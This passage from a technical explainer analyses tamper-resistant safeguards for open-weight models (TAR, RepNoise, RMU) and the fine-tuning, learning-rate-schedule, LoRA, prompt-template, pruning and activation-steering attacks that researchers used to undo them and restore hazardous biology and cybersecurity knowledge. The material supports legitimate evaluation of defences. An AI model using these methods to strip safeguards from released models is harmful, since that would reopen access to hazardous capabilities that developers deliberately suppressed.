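To update θ, the developer needs to know how a small change in the starting weights would affect the loss at the end of the attack. An exact answer means differentiating through every step of the attack, which requires second derivatives and is impractical for a model with eight billion weights. TAR uses a first-order approximation instead. It writes the attacked weights as the starting weights plus a change,

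attack(θ) = θ + Δ

and treats Δ as a constant, although it really depends on θ. The gradient at the attacked weights then serves as the gradient for the original weights. This is a straight-through estimator, so called because the gradient passes through the attack unaltered. The same approximation underlies first-order MAML, a simplified form of a well-known meta-learning method.

Suppose, for example, the model has a single weight θ that starts at 1, and the attacker's loss is (θ − 4)², so the attacker wants to move the weight to 4. The gradient is 2(θ − 4). With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves the weight from 1 to 1.6, and the second to 2.08. Let the defender's loss be the square of the attacked weight, which is 2.08² ≈ 4.33. Its gradient with respect to the attacked weight is 2 × 2.08 = 4.16.

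TAR applies this gradient of 4.16 to the original weight, again with a step size of 0.1, which moves θ from 1 to 0.584. If the attacker repeats the same two steps from there, the weight goes to 1.27 and then to 1.81, and the defender's loss is 3.29. The attack achieves less than before, as intended.

The exact gradient is smaller because each attack step multiplies the influence of the starting point by 0.8. After two steps, a change of 1 in θ changes the result by only 0.64, so the exact gradient is 0.64 × 4.16 ≈ 2.66. Here the shortcut gets the direction right and harmlessly overestimates the size. With billions of weights that influence one another, it can get the direction wrong too.

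The first-order approximation gets worse as the attack gets longer. After 64 steps in this example, the influence of the starting point has shrunk to 0.8⁶⁴, or less than a millionth, so the attacker reaches 4 from practically anywhere, whatever the defender does to θ. The exact gradient would be close to zero, but the first-order gradient would be about 8 and would keep pushing θ downwards for no benefit. In real networks, an attack can end in many different places depending on where it starts, and TAR relies on this. But the approximation can't be used to tell whether a starting point stops an attacker or only looks as if it should, so the only way to find out is to run real attacks on the finished model.

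### Why TAR maximises entropy

The attacker trains the model to lower its cross-entropy on hazardous text. Cross-entropy is the prediction loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. An obvious defence is to make this loss as high as possible after the attack, as MLAC does.

Tamirisa and colleagues ran into two problems when they trained Llama 3 to maximise the attacker's cross-entropy loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training diverge. When they capped it, the model learned to make the loss very high only at the start of the attack. Within a few steps the loss fell and stayed low. The released weights would have looked safe, but an attacker could have undone the safeguard with almost no effort.

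TAR maximises entropy instead, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over Llama 3's whole vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the entropy is at most log 128,256 ≈ 11.76, which it reaches when the model assigns every token the same probability. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any of the 64 steps.

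Cross-entropy and entropy can rank the same two models differently, as an example with a vocabulary of four tokens shows. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, one wrong token 0.997, and the other two 0.001 each. Its cross-entropy is 6.9, but its entropy is only 0.02 because nearly all the probability is on one token. A second model gives each token 0.25, so its cross-entropy and entropy are both 1.39, the maximum entropy for four tokens. The first model is much better defended by the cross-entropy measure, the two tie if cross-entropy is capped at 1.39, and the second is better defended by the entropy measure.

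Like WMDP scores far below chance, the first model's mistakes are too consistent to come from ignorance, and an attacker may only need to reverse the last part of the computation. That would explain why the attacker's loss recovered so fast, though Tamirisa and colleagues present the difference mainly as an observation. They reason that predictions can't stay spread out and become accurate at the same time, so if entropy is still high after the attack, the attacker has failed to lower the cross-entropy.

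### The attacks on hazardous knowledge

Tamirisa's team made a separate defended model for each of the three WMDP subjects. They attacked the biosecurity model in 26 ways and the other two in 24 ways each. Each attack fine-tuned the model for 500 steps. The attacks differed in their training text, learning rate, batch size (the number of examples per step) and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights). The team ran each attack on TAR three times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

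| Subject | Defence | Unrelated MMLU subjects | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
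| | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

On these figures, TAR resisted attack far better than the other available defences. Attacks on the RMU model restored biosecurity accuracy to within six points of the undefended model, and LLMU and two simpler baselines did about as badly. The TAR model's biosecurity accuracy stayed around ten points above chance, and the attacks had no measurable effect on its chemistry accuracy.

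TAR also did far more damage to the model's other abilities. The biosecurity model lost 12.6 points on unrelated MMLU subjects, about 30% of its accuracy above chance, while RMU lost 1.5 points. The TAR model probably lost more in biology itself, which the MMLU column doesn't show, and would be of little use to a student of cell biology. Most of its biosecurity training used ordinary biology: passages from a large text collection that another language model had labelled as cellular biology, and a public biology dataset called Camel.

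Comparisons with two related methods show why the capability column matters. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted MLAC to Llama 3, along with SOPHON, which another group had designed for image classifiers and small image generators. After attack, the SOPHON model scored 28.3% on biosecurity, which is lower, and therefore better, than TAR's score. But it scored only 27.2% on the unrelated MMLU subjects, barely above guessing, so the model was no longer usable. The MLAC model kept 49.1% on those subjects, but attacks raised its biosecurity score to 50.6%. TAR did better than MLAC on both measures, which supports the switch to entropy, although a team adapting another group's method may not get the best results from it.

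TAR's average of 35.2% is consistent with either a small recovery in all 26 biosecurity attacks or a full recovery in about six of them. Twenty of the attacks used only the collection of cellular-biology passages that TAR had trained against, and varied the optimiser or some other setting. Only two used a hazardous biology dataset that was new to TAR. None of the chemistry or cybersecurity attacks used a new dataset, because the team could not find a second one of equal quality. The results are good evidence that changing a setting or two usually won't break TAR, but much weaker evidence of how it would fare against an attacker who uses different data.

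An earlier version of the paper tracked an attack that fine-tuned the model on biology for 1,000 steps. The attacker's cross-entropy loss on the TAR model stopped improving after 200 steps and never fell below 7. A loss of 7 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about one in 1,100, which is too low to write coherent text. On the LLMU model, the same attack took fewer than 20 steps to reach the range of loss where hazardous knowledge usually returns. The plateau also tended to be higher and last longer when the simulated attacks in training were longer. The team compared lengths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, and settled on 64 to keep the amount of computation manageable.

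TAR still allows some fine-tuning. Blocking all of it would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the weights. The team fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its accuracy on MMLU's economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. These figures also predate the revision. The result is encouraging, but economics is far from biology, and fine-tuning on medical text, as a hospital might want to do, would be a harder test.

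### The attempt to protect refusals

TAR can also protect refusal training, with a different tamper-resistance loss. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers. The defender then computes the loss used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a training method that compares pairs of answers. This loss is low when the model favours a refusal over a harmful answer to the same request. After 100 rounds, the model favoured the refusal almost every time throughout the simulated attacks.

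In the real tests, it complied with most harmful requests. The team attacked it in five ways, each with ten passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant goes along with harmful instructions. These are the average success rates on HarmBench:

| Model | MT-Bench before attack | HarmBench success before attack | HarmBench success after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, no added defence | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
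| RR | 8.0 | 1.4% | 84.8% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

After attack, TAR's advantage over no defence is under nine points. (The paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%, which doesn't match its table.) Before any attack, the TAR model also complied with harmful requests more than twice as often as the undefended model. Tamirisa and colleagues reply that this figure was not their priority and that future work could combine TAR with a strong initial safeguard such as RR. But they define the problem as requiring high safety both before and after tampering. Most people who download a model never tamper with its refusals, and for them TAR made the model worse. It also lowered the model's conversation score by 1.8 points, so it's hard to see why a developer would use TAR.

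The gap between the simulated and real attacks may have two causes. The real attacks used a different dataset. Also, a model can prefer a refusal to one particular harmful answer and still write a different harmful answer, so preferring a refusal is an easier test than refusing.

### Stated limits

TAR doesn't withstand low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA), as Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge. All of their simulated attackers changed all the weights, and the two test attacks that used LoRA succeeded. This is a serious gap because LoRA also takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Tamirisa's team also lists learning rates outside the range used in training as a weakness. The other limits they state are that TAR is restricted to fine-tuning attacks and that simulating attacks on larger models would take more compute.

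The TAR team suspected that the LoRA problem would be easy to fix, because they had already fixed a similar one. Early versions of TAR failed against attackers who trained on harmless and hazardous text in successive stages. In an ablation that left such attackers out of training, this attack restored biosecurity accuracy to 63.9%, and accuracy averaged 50.2% across all attacks. Adding a 64-step version of the attack to training lowered those figures to 24.7% and 31.3%.

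Tamirisa's team rightly takes this as evidence that developers can patch individual weaknesses, but it also means that nearly half of TAR's apparent resistance depended on including the right attack in advance. Developers can patch such gaps only until the weights are public. The team concedes that tamper resistance raises an attacker's initial costs and that someone can eventually get around it.

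### How the claims narrowed

The early version of the paper claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Most of its 28 attacks ran for 1,000 steps, and some ran for 5,000. The version that Tamirisa and colleagues published at ICLR changes this to "hundreds of steps" and reports at most 26 attacks of 500 steps. The early abstract called tamper resistance a tractable problem, while the later one says only that progress is possible. The later paper also states explicitly that it doesn't cover jailbreaks, which work through the prompt without changing the weights.

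Part of the reason was contamination in the training data. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance*, that they had found it in the instruction-following part of the retain set. They trained a replacement biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2, and asked people to use it for evaluations. An appendix to the revised paper also mentions a bug in the random seed of the data loader, which feeds text to the model during training.

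TAR did somewhat worse in the corrected biosecurity results. Its average score after attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the attacks were shorter. RMU's score rose more, from 57.7% to 64.9%, so TAR's lead grew by about three points. Post-attack scores in chemistry and cybersecurity hardly changed. The revision therefore left the comparison with older methods intact. It mainly reduced the claimed resistance to retraining, which is now 500 steps, about eight times the length of the attacks used in TAR's training.

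## Did TAR hold up when others repeated the tests?

TAR largely did not hold up. In December 2024, Qi and colleagues from Princeton and Google re-tested TAR's biosecurity model and found that attacks the TAR team had reported as failures could succeed if run a few more times.

The two groups were on good terms. In their original paper, Tamirisa and colleagues had thanked five of the critics for useful discussions, and the critics checked with them that the re-tests reproduced the method correctly. One critic, Peter Henderson, had led the work on self-destructing models that TAR grew out of. The critics attacked the published checkpoints, mostly the corrected TAR-Bio-v2, which the TAR team had asked them to use. They used only fine-tuning, the one kind of attack that TAR's developers claimed it could withstand.

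### The same attacks, five times each

Qi's team began with three attacks from the original TAR paper. Each fine-tuned all the weights for 1,000 steps on biology texts from the forget set. According to the TAR paper, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised accuracy on WMDP biosecurity to about 45%. Qi's team ran each attack five times with the TAR team's code, changing only the random seed, which determines the order in which the model sees the texts.

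For each of the three attacks, the best of the five runs raised accuracy above 60%. In the critics' tests, TAR-Bio-v2 scored 28.1% before any attack and undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 71.1%, so the best runs recovered roughly three quarters of the accuracy that TAR had removed.

The original figures fell within the range of the five new runs, so they were not wrong. But the outcomes varied so much that a single run was a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A single test will then make the defence look sound 80% of the time. An attacker who tries five times has a 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67% chance of at least one success, and with ten tries the chance is 89%. The attacker can ask each copy some test questions to find out which worked, then delete the rest.

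The TAR team's code may have hidden this variation. Qi and colleagues found that one step in preparing the data could turn off shuffling or replace the chosen seed with a default one. Runs that were meant to differ might then have used the same texts in the same order. This is probably the data-loader bug that the revised TAR paper mentions.

### Small changes to the attack

The TAR team wrote its own training code for the attacks. When Qi's team repeated them with a widely used and debugged trainer from Hugging Face, the attacks succeeded more consistently. A defender who writes the attack code has little reason to notice that it works badly, because a failed attack also looks like evidence of a strong defence.

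The critics then changed only the schedule of one of the three attacks, which sets how the step size changes during training. They kept the data, number of steps and computation the same. The original attack gave erratic results and sometimes failed. With the new schedule, it recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, even with the TAR team's code. People who train models routinely adjust schedules, so an attacker wouldn't need to know anything about TAR to try this.

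Qi's team also confirmed that LoRA attacks largely break TAR, as Tamirisa's team had already reported. LoRA accounted for only two of the 28 attacks in the original paper, and so for 7% of the average. Twenty of the 28 were variations on fine-tuning with the same biology texts. Qi and colleagues object that an average over such similar attacks depends heavily on which ones the defender includes. A defender could improve the average by adding more variations of an attack that already fails.

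The attacks took little computing power. The critics roughly estimate that a typical attack needed just under 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Pre-training an eight-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, so the attack used about a millionth as much computation.

### Why some attacks had failed

To find out why the original attacks failed, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at each step. In two of the attacks, the loss rose sharply within the first few steps because the initial gradients were enormous. Qi and colleagues suspect that these gradients caused huge, unintended changes to the weights and broke the model.

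An example with a single weight w shows how this can happen. Suppose the loss is 50w², so the gradient is 100w, and training starts at w = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the first step moves w to 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9, and the loss rises from 50 to 4,050. The second step moves w to 81, and the loss passes 300,000. With a step size of 0.005, the first two steps move w to 0.5 and then 0.25, and the loss falls to about 3. Both runs start the same distance from the best value, w = 0, and the first fails only because its steps are too big for such a steep slope.

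TAR's training could easily have produced a slope like this. The tamper-resistance loss is low whenever a simulated attack leaves the model's predictions spread over many tokens. That can happen because the model has no knowledge left to recover or because the attack has wrecked the model, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two. The plateau that Tamirisa's team had observed, where the attacker's loss never fell below 7, may therefore have come from damage to the model rather than a lack of recoverable knowledge.

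When the critics kept the first steps stable, the loss fell smoothly to nearly zero. They conclude that TAR's effectiveness may depend on instability at the start of fine-tuning. If so, TAR offers weak protection, because unstable training is a common problem with well-known fixes.

A second experiment tested more directly whether the knowledge was still there. Qi and colleagues argue that if a model has really lost some information, training it on text without that information should not bring it back. They fine-tuned TAR-Bio-v2 on the biology part of the retain set, the ordinary biology that TAR was meant to preserve, and the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions largely recovered.

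New learning probably explains little of the recovery, even though WMDP asks about knowledge adjacent to the truly dangerous kind and some of the answers might appear in ordinary biology texts. The critics also tested the model on WMDP's chemistry and cybersecurity questions, and with some attacks and seeds, fine-tuning on biology alone restored accuracy there too. Biology passages can hardly have taught the model about software vulnerabilities, so it must still have had that knowledge, and the biosecurity safeguard had been interfering with its use.

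### A different prompt

Attacking the first checkpoint, TAR-Bio-v1, required no training. WMDP tests normally give the model a bare question and take the most likely letter as its answer, and the checkpoint scored about 25% this way. Qi's team put the same questions in Llama 3's chat template, the standard formatting that marks the user's text and where the model's reply begins.

The model then tended to answer in sentences that didn't start with an option letter, so the usual scoring no longer worked. The critics had GPT-4o and, separately, human readers identify the option each reply chose. Accuracy was above 45% by either method, and the true figure may be somewhat higher because the critics counted replies with no identifiable choice as wrong. Adding only the template's start-of-text marker raised the usual letter-based score from 24.0% to 39.8%.

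Retraining on corrected data fixed this problem. The retrained checkpoint, TAR-Bio-v2, scored between 24% and 28% on the letter-based test in all four combinations of template and opening marker, and its full replies didn't show higher accuracy either. But it was much worse at discussing harmless biology.

### Damage to other abilities

The TAR paper measured the loss of general ability mainly with MMLU, which requires only a one-letter answer to each question. Qi and colleagues added tests that require longer answers. The results below are for the undefended model and both TAR checkpoints.

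| Test | No defence | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| MATH (harder maths problems) | 20.4% | 3.8% | 4.2% |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (short programming tasks) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
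| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Sorry-Bench (compliance with harmful requests) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| HEx-PHI (compliance with harmful requests) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

TAR-Bio-v2 lost 11 points on MMLU and nearly all of its score on GSM8K, where answers take several sentences of working. Its reply to a problem about a woman selling duck eggs started with her name and the number of eggs, then broke down into fragments of words and code. It also sometimes failed to give its answer in the required format, so formatting may explain part of the drop, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. *TamperBench* later measured a fall from about 45% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and attributed only eight of those points to formatting.

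Qi's team ran each test with and without the opening marker, and these scores are the better of the two results. With the marker, TAR-Bio-v2 solved 0.1% of the GSM8K problems and none of the programming tasks, while the marker hardly changed the undefended model's scores on either.

To test harmless biology, the critics had GPT-4o write 100 basic questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and checked them by hand. TAR-Bio-v2 often replied with gibberish. They measured this by perplexity, which is calculated from the probabilities that another model, here the older GPT-2, assigns to each of the n tokens in a reply:

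perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p )

A perplexity of 16 means that GPT-2's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. Replies from the undefended model had a perplexity of 3.8, compared with 5.0 for TAR-Bio-v1 and 16.4 for TAR-Bio-v2. With the opening marker, the figure for TAR-Bio-v2 rose to 91.6. A developer who released TAR-Bio-v2 would give up most of its use in biology teaching to protect against attacks that often still worked.

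Both checkpoints also complied more often with other kinds of harmful requests, which nobody would have noticed from the WMDP and MMLU scores. Qi and colleagues think the long training against biology attacks may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training.

### The same problems in RepNoise

The critics also re-tested one other defence, RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text towards noise. They tested the version of Llama-2-7B-Chat that RepNoise's developers had published, using the same 0-to-1 harmfulness score.

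The original attack code never shuffled the training examples, and the model always chose the most likely next token when answering, so every run gave the same result. Qi's team reproduced the published scores, then turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended model given the same attack. With the standard Hugging Face trainer, this happened consistently.

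The RepNoise team's original attack code also mistakenly trained the model to predict the filler tokens added to short texts to make every text in a batch the same length. Qi's team trained only on the answers, as is usual, which may partly explain why their attacks worked better.

About 75% of the test items also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, which weakens the original evidence that RepNoise had done more than memorise its training examples. The critics therefore assembled a new attack set of 4,986 examples and 699 new test questions, with no overlap between any of the sets. After fine-tuning, they found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

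Finally, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model separately on two sets of only 100 examples, neither of which contained a harmful question. One set taught the model to take on an obedient persona, and the other consisted of ordinary instructions. Both largely restored the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The RepNoise team had claimed protection only against attackers whose data resembled its own, so this result doesn't contradict that claim, but it does count against the team's explanation that RepNoise removes harmful information from the model.

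### What TAR still offers

TAR did make some attacks less reliable. Two of the original three attacks still failed in some runs, and an inexperienced attacker might see a ruined model and give up. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases and that later versions could improve, but they caution against over-reliance on these defences "in their current state".

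If one run in five succeeds, an attacker needs five runs on average, which take about five millionths of the original pre-training compute. That is a negligible obstacle for anyone with a serious purpose, and a better schedule removes most of it.

The critics' attacks ran for 1,000 steps, well within the 5,000 that the TAR paper claimed to resist at the time. The revised paper claims resistance only to 500-step attacks, but later evidence goes against this narrower claim too. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked a TAR-defended version of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five strengths. In four of the five attacks, WMDP biology accuracy returned to between 61% and 64% within about 65 to 125 steps on average. Under the gentlest attack, it was still 31% after 510 steps, compared with 56% for an RMU model. In the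 four successful attacks, TAR lasted two to three times as long as RMU, which is a real improvement but a small one in absolute terms.

In this paper, RepNoise's first author and colleagues distinguish a safety regime, where a safeguard only has to prevent accidents, from a security regime, where it has to withstand deliberate attack. This matches the distinction Qi and colleagues make between average-case and worst-case claims. They regard protection against accidents as worthwhile progress even if a determined attacker can get past it.

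TAR gives mixed protection against users restoring the hazardous knowledge by accident. Fine-tuning on economics probably won't restore it, since the TAR team's own test with economics texts left the WMDP score at chance. But a biology department that fine-tunes the model on ordinary biology might well restore it, as the retain-set experiment suggests. Biologists also have the most reason to retrain the model, because the released version answers their questions so badly.

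### Rating safeguards like safes

Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims that others can check. They cite the precedent of the TL-15 rating, which certifies only that a safe can resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

A model could be rated as a safe is, by the tools it resists and for how long. The tools would be kinds of attack, such as full fine-tuning or LoRA, and the time would be a number of steps or an amount of computation. A developer could leave out a kind of attack but would have to say so. TAR's revised claim already has roughly this form, since it covers 500 steps of fine-tuning and lists LoRA as a weakness. However, LoRA is a common way to fine-tune models, so excluding it weakens the claim much as excluding ordinary drills would weaken a safe's rating.

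The critics recommend that testers repeat each attack with different seeds and report the worst result for the defender. Testers should also use well-established training code and measure damage on a broad range of tasks. Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, they should change the prompt format and fine-tune the model on unrelated data to see whether the knowledge returns.

Most importantly, the attacks should be adaptive, meaning that testers study how a defence works and then design an attack to defeat it. Qi's team did this when it traced TAR's resistance to the unstable first steps. Several team members had seen the need for adaptive attacks in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. Defences in that field have repeatedly appeared at leading conferences and then failed against slightly modified attacks.

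The comparison with safes has limits. A safe that holds out for fifteen minutes is useful to a shopkeeper because an alarm may bring the police in that time. Nobody will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded a model, so for open weights a rating measures how much work an attack takes rather than how long it delays the attacker. Burglars also have to open every safe separately, whereas one person who removes a model's safeguard can upload the result for everyone else. A rating of 500 steps would therefore have to deter the most capable attacker willing to share, and 500 steps is a modest amount of work for an 8B model.

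## Was the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Most of the knowledge was only hidden. Recovery after retraining doesn't prove this by itself, because the attacker may have taught the model the facts again. A model with no virology in its training data would also improve on WMDP if someone fine-tuned it on enough virology papers.

If the dangerous facts were removed from the weights, an attacker needs texts containing them to retrain the model, and someone who already has those texts has less need of it. Harmless text may be enough to bring back facts that were only hidden, as Qi's team saw when fine-tuning TAR on ordinary biology sometimes restored answers about cybersecurity.

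Researchers often count how many training steps a model needs to recover the facts. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this count lacks a baseline, because nobody knows how many steps the same model would need to learn the facts from scratch. Recovery in 100 steps could mean that the model relearned the facts or that training uncovered knowledge it still had. A defence that only slows fine-tuning would also appear to have removed knowledge.

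### Testing on facts the attacker never had

Deeb and Roger solve this by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others. Suppose a developer unlearns that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. The attacker then retrains the model on the first fact only. Pac-Man's release date can't be inferred from that fact, so if the model now gets the date right too, the information must have still been in its weights. Retraining can have this effect because the developer suppressed both facts in the same way, and weakening the suppression for one may weaken it for the other.

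They define removal with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights after its original training, U is the unlearning procedure, and Y is the correct answer to a question. The paper's example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The true answer is 1948, but in an imagined second world it is 1949, and all the training texts there give that date. A developer trains a model in each world and then uses the unlearning procedure to remove the date. If the procedure removes the information completely, nobody can tell from the final weights which world a model came from.

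An attacker's success puts a lower limit on the information left in the weights. Suppose the two years are equally likely beforehand, and the attacker gets the right one out of the model with probability p. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory,

I(U(θ); Y) ≥ 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If p is 0.9, H(p) is about 0.47, so the recovery proves that the weights still hold at least 0.53 of the one bit needed to answer the question. If p is 0.5, the lower limit is zero, so the failed attack doesn't prove that the information is gone. The weights may hold nothing, or they may hold the whole answer in a form the attacker failed to reach.

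For their experiments, Deeb and Roger use a simpler measure, the recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Both accuracies are measured on the facts held back from the attacker. In a hypothetical case, unlearning lowers a model's accuracy to 30%, retraining raises it to 66%, and the original model scores 75% after the same retraining. The recovery rate is 66/75, or 88%. Retraining the original model as well accounts for any improvement that comes only from practice with the question format.

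The recovery rate makes unlearning look a little less effective than it was, because it counts correct guesses. A model that had lost every fact would still score about 25% by guessing, which in this example is a recovery rate of 33%. Measured above chance, the retrained model regained 41 of the original's 50 points, or 82%.

### At least 88% came back

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and used four sets of facts. The first consisted of twentieth-century events and their dates, with wrong options only a few years off so that a rough sense of the period wouldn't help. The second came from MMLU, with subjects grouped so that the groups shared little information. For the third, they took WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions and removed near-duplicates and questions that test skills, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions. The model had learned the facts in these three sets in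 pre-training. The fourth set paired random names with random birth years, so they had to fine-tune the model on it first.

They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions, retrained on four groups (628 facts) and tested on the fifth. They did this twice with different test groups and averaged the results. The averages have a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points.

The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference and random incorrect answers. Gradient difference makes the model worse at predicting the forget set and keeps it good at predicting the retain set:

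L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

The random incorrect answers method trains the model on false statements, one for each wrong option. All three methods were applied to facts written as ordinary sentences, while the retraining and the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't do well just by making the model bad at multiple choice. In the main results, unlearning was allowed to reduce accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep by at most 5% of the original model's accuracy.

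RMU and gradient difference lowered accuracy on the unlearned facts considerably, and training on random incorrect answers lowered it less. After retraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of pre-trained facts. Because the attacker had never trained on the tested facts, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Stronger unlearning didn't solve the problem. Deeb and Roger applied RMU more strongly to the historical dates until accuracy on the retained material fell to 25%, the level expected from random guessing. By then the model was useless for other purposes, but retraining still brought back most of the dates.

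They also tried the test on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught Llama the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning never changed the first half, so the facts had to still be there. They used other people's birthdays as the retain set to make the hiding more selective. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when other facts of the same kind are not hidden, though this was an artificial case.

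### Facts added by fine-tuning

Unlearning looked much more successful on the random birthdays when Deeb and Roger taught and unlearned them in the usual way, with all layers free to change. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answers. Since no model can score above 100%, accuracy after retraining must also have been below 35% for those two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same retraining, so the two methods may have removed most of the information.

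The first version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining recovered the facts. But its dataset accidentally listed some names twice with different birthdays. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and most of the recovery disappeared once Deeb and Roger corrected the data. They still have only one dataset of this kind, and they leave open how easily unlearning can remove fine-tuned facts in general.

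They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. The model had learned the birthdays in one short burst of training just before unlearning, so training in the other direction might have cancelled it. But it had probably learned virology from many documents, in many contexts, over the whole of pre-training.

This casts doubt on the popular practice of testing unlearning with invented facts. The TOFU benchmark, for example, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Invented facts are convenient because the developer knows exactly when the model learned them, but the model has to learn them by fine-tuning. A method that does well on TOFU may only be good at reversing recent training, while dangerous knowledge usually comes from pre-training.

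Invented facts can also return after unlearning. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) took a version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained on TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them. They then tried to recover the ten full names with two kinds of harmless training data: other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and questions asking for the full names of different authors. In one test, the unlearning method was gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly. Training on questions about the same authors recovered none of the names, while training on name questions about different authors recovered them after a few updates.

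Yoon and colleagues trace this to the wording of the answers, nearly all of which begin with a phrase like "The full name of the author is". Unlearning suppressed that phrase more than the name after it. Training on the same phrase with other names restored the phrase, and the old names came back with it. When they reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names stopped coming back once unlearning had run for 50 steps. Deeb and Roger had also written each birthday in several ways, which may partly explain why their results were better.

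### Clearing the noise from RMU

A model can satisfy RMU's loss with a shortcut, by recognising hazardous text and adding a large vector to its activations. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B seems to do roughly this. On hazardous prompts, its activations are much like the original model's until the layer RMU targets, where their norm suddenly becomes much larger. The later layers then receive a residual stream full of noise.

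Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, removed the noise without retraining. They compared the average activations of the original and unlearned models on hazardous questions, which gave them one direction per layer. As the unlearned model ran, they removed the part of its activations that lay along those directions. Accuracy on WMDP biology rose from 29.9% to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's 64.4%, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. A single vector per layer can't contain the answers to 1,273 biology questions, so the answers must have come from the model's weights.

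They tried several other attacks on the same model, and also attacked versions trained with NPO and DPO for comparison. NPO (negative preference optimisation) is an unlearning method that treats hazardous answers as examples of what not to write. The DPO version had ordinary refusal training, which taught it to prefer refusals on the same topics. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology.

| What was done to the model | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusals) |
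|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Reading answers from the middle layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Removing one direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting 1–2.4% of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised string before the question | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

In the pruning test, Łucki and colleagues deleted weights that mattered on hazardous text but not for general ability. In the RMU model these were only 0.9% of all weights, yet deleting them raised accuracy by 24 points. Deleting weights can hardly teach a model biology, so these weights had evidently been helping to block knowledge the model still had.

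RMU was easier to undo than refusal training by every method in the table except reading from the middle layers, although unlearning is supposed to remove knowledge that refusal training only hides. NPO was harder to undo, and Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in it. But NPO also lowered MMLU accuracy by six points, and training the NPO model on 1,000 examples of non-hazardous text fully restored its biology score.

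### Recovery from unrelated text

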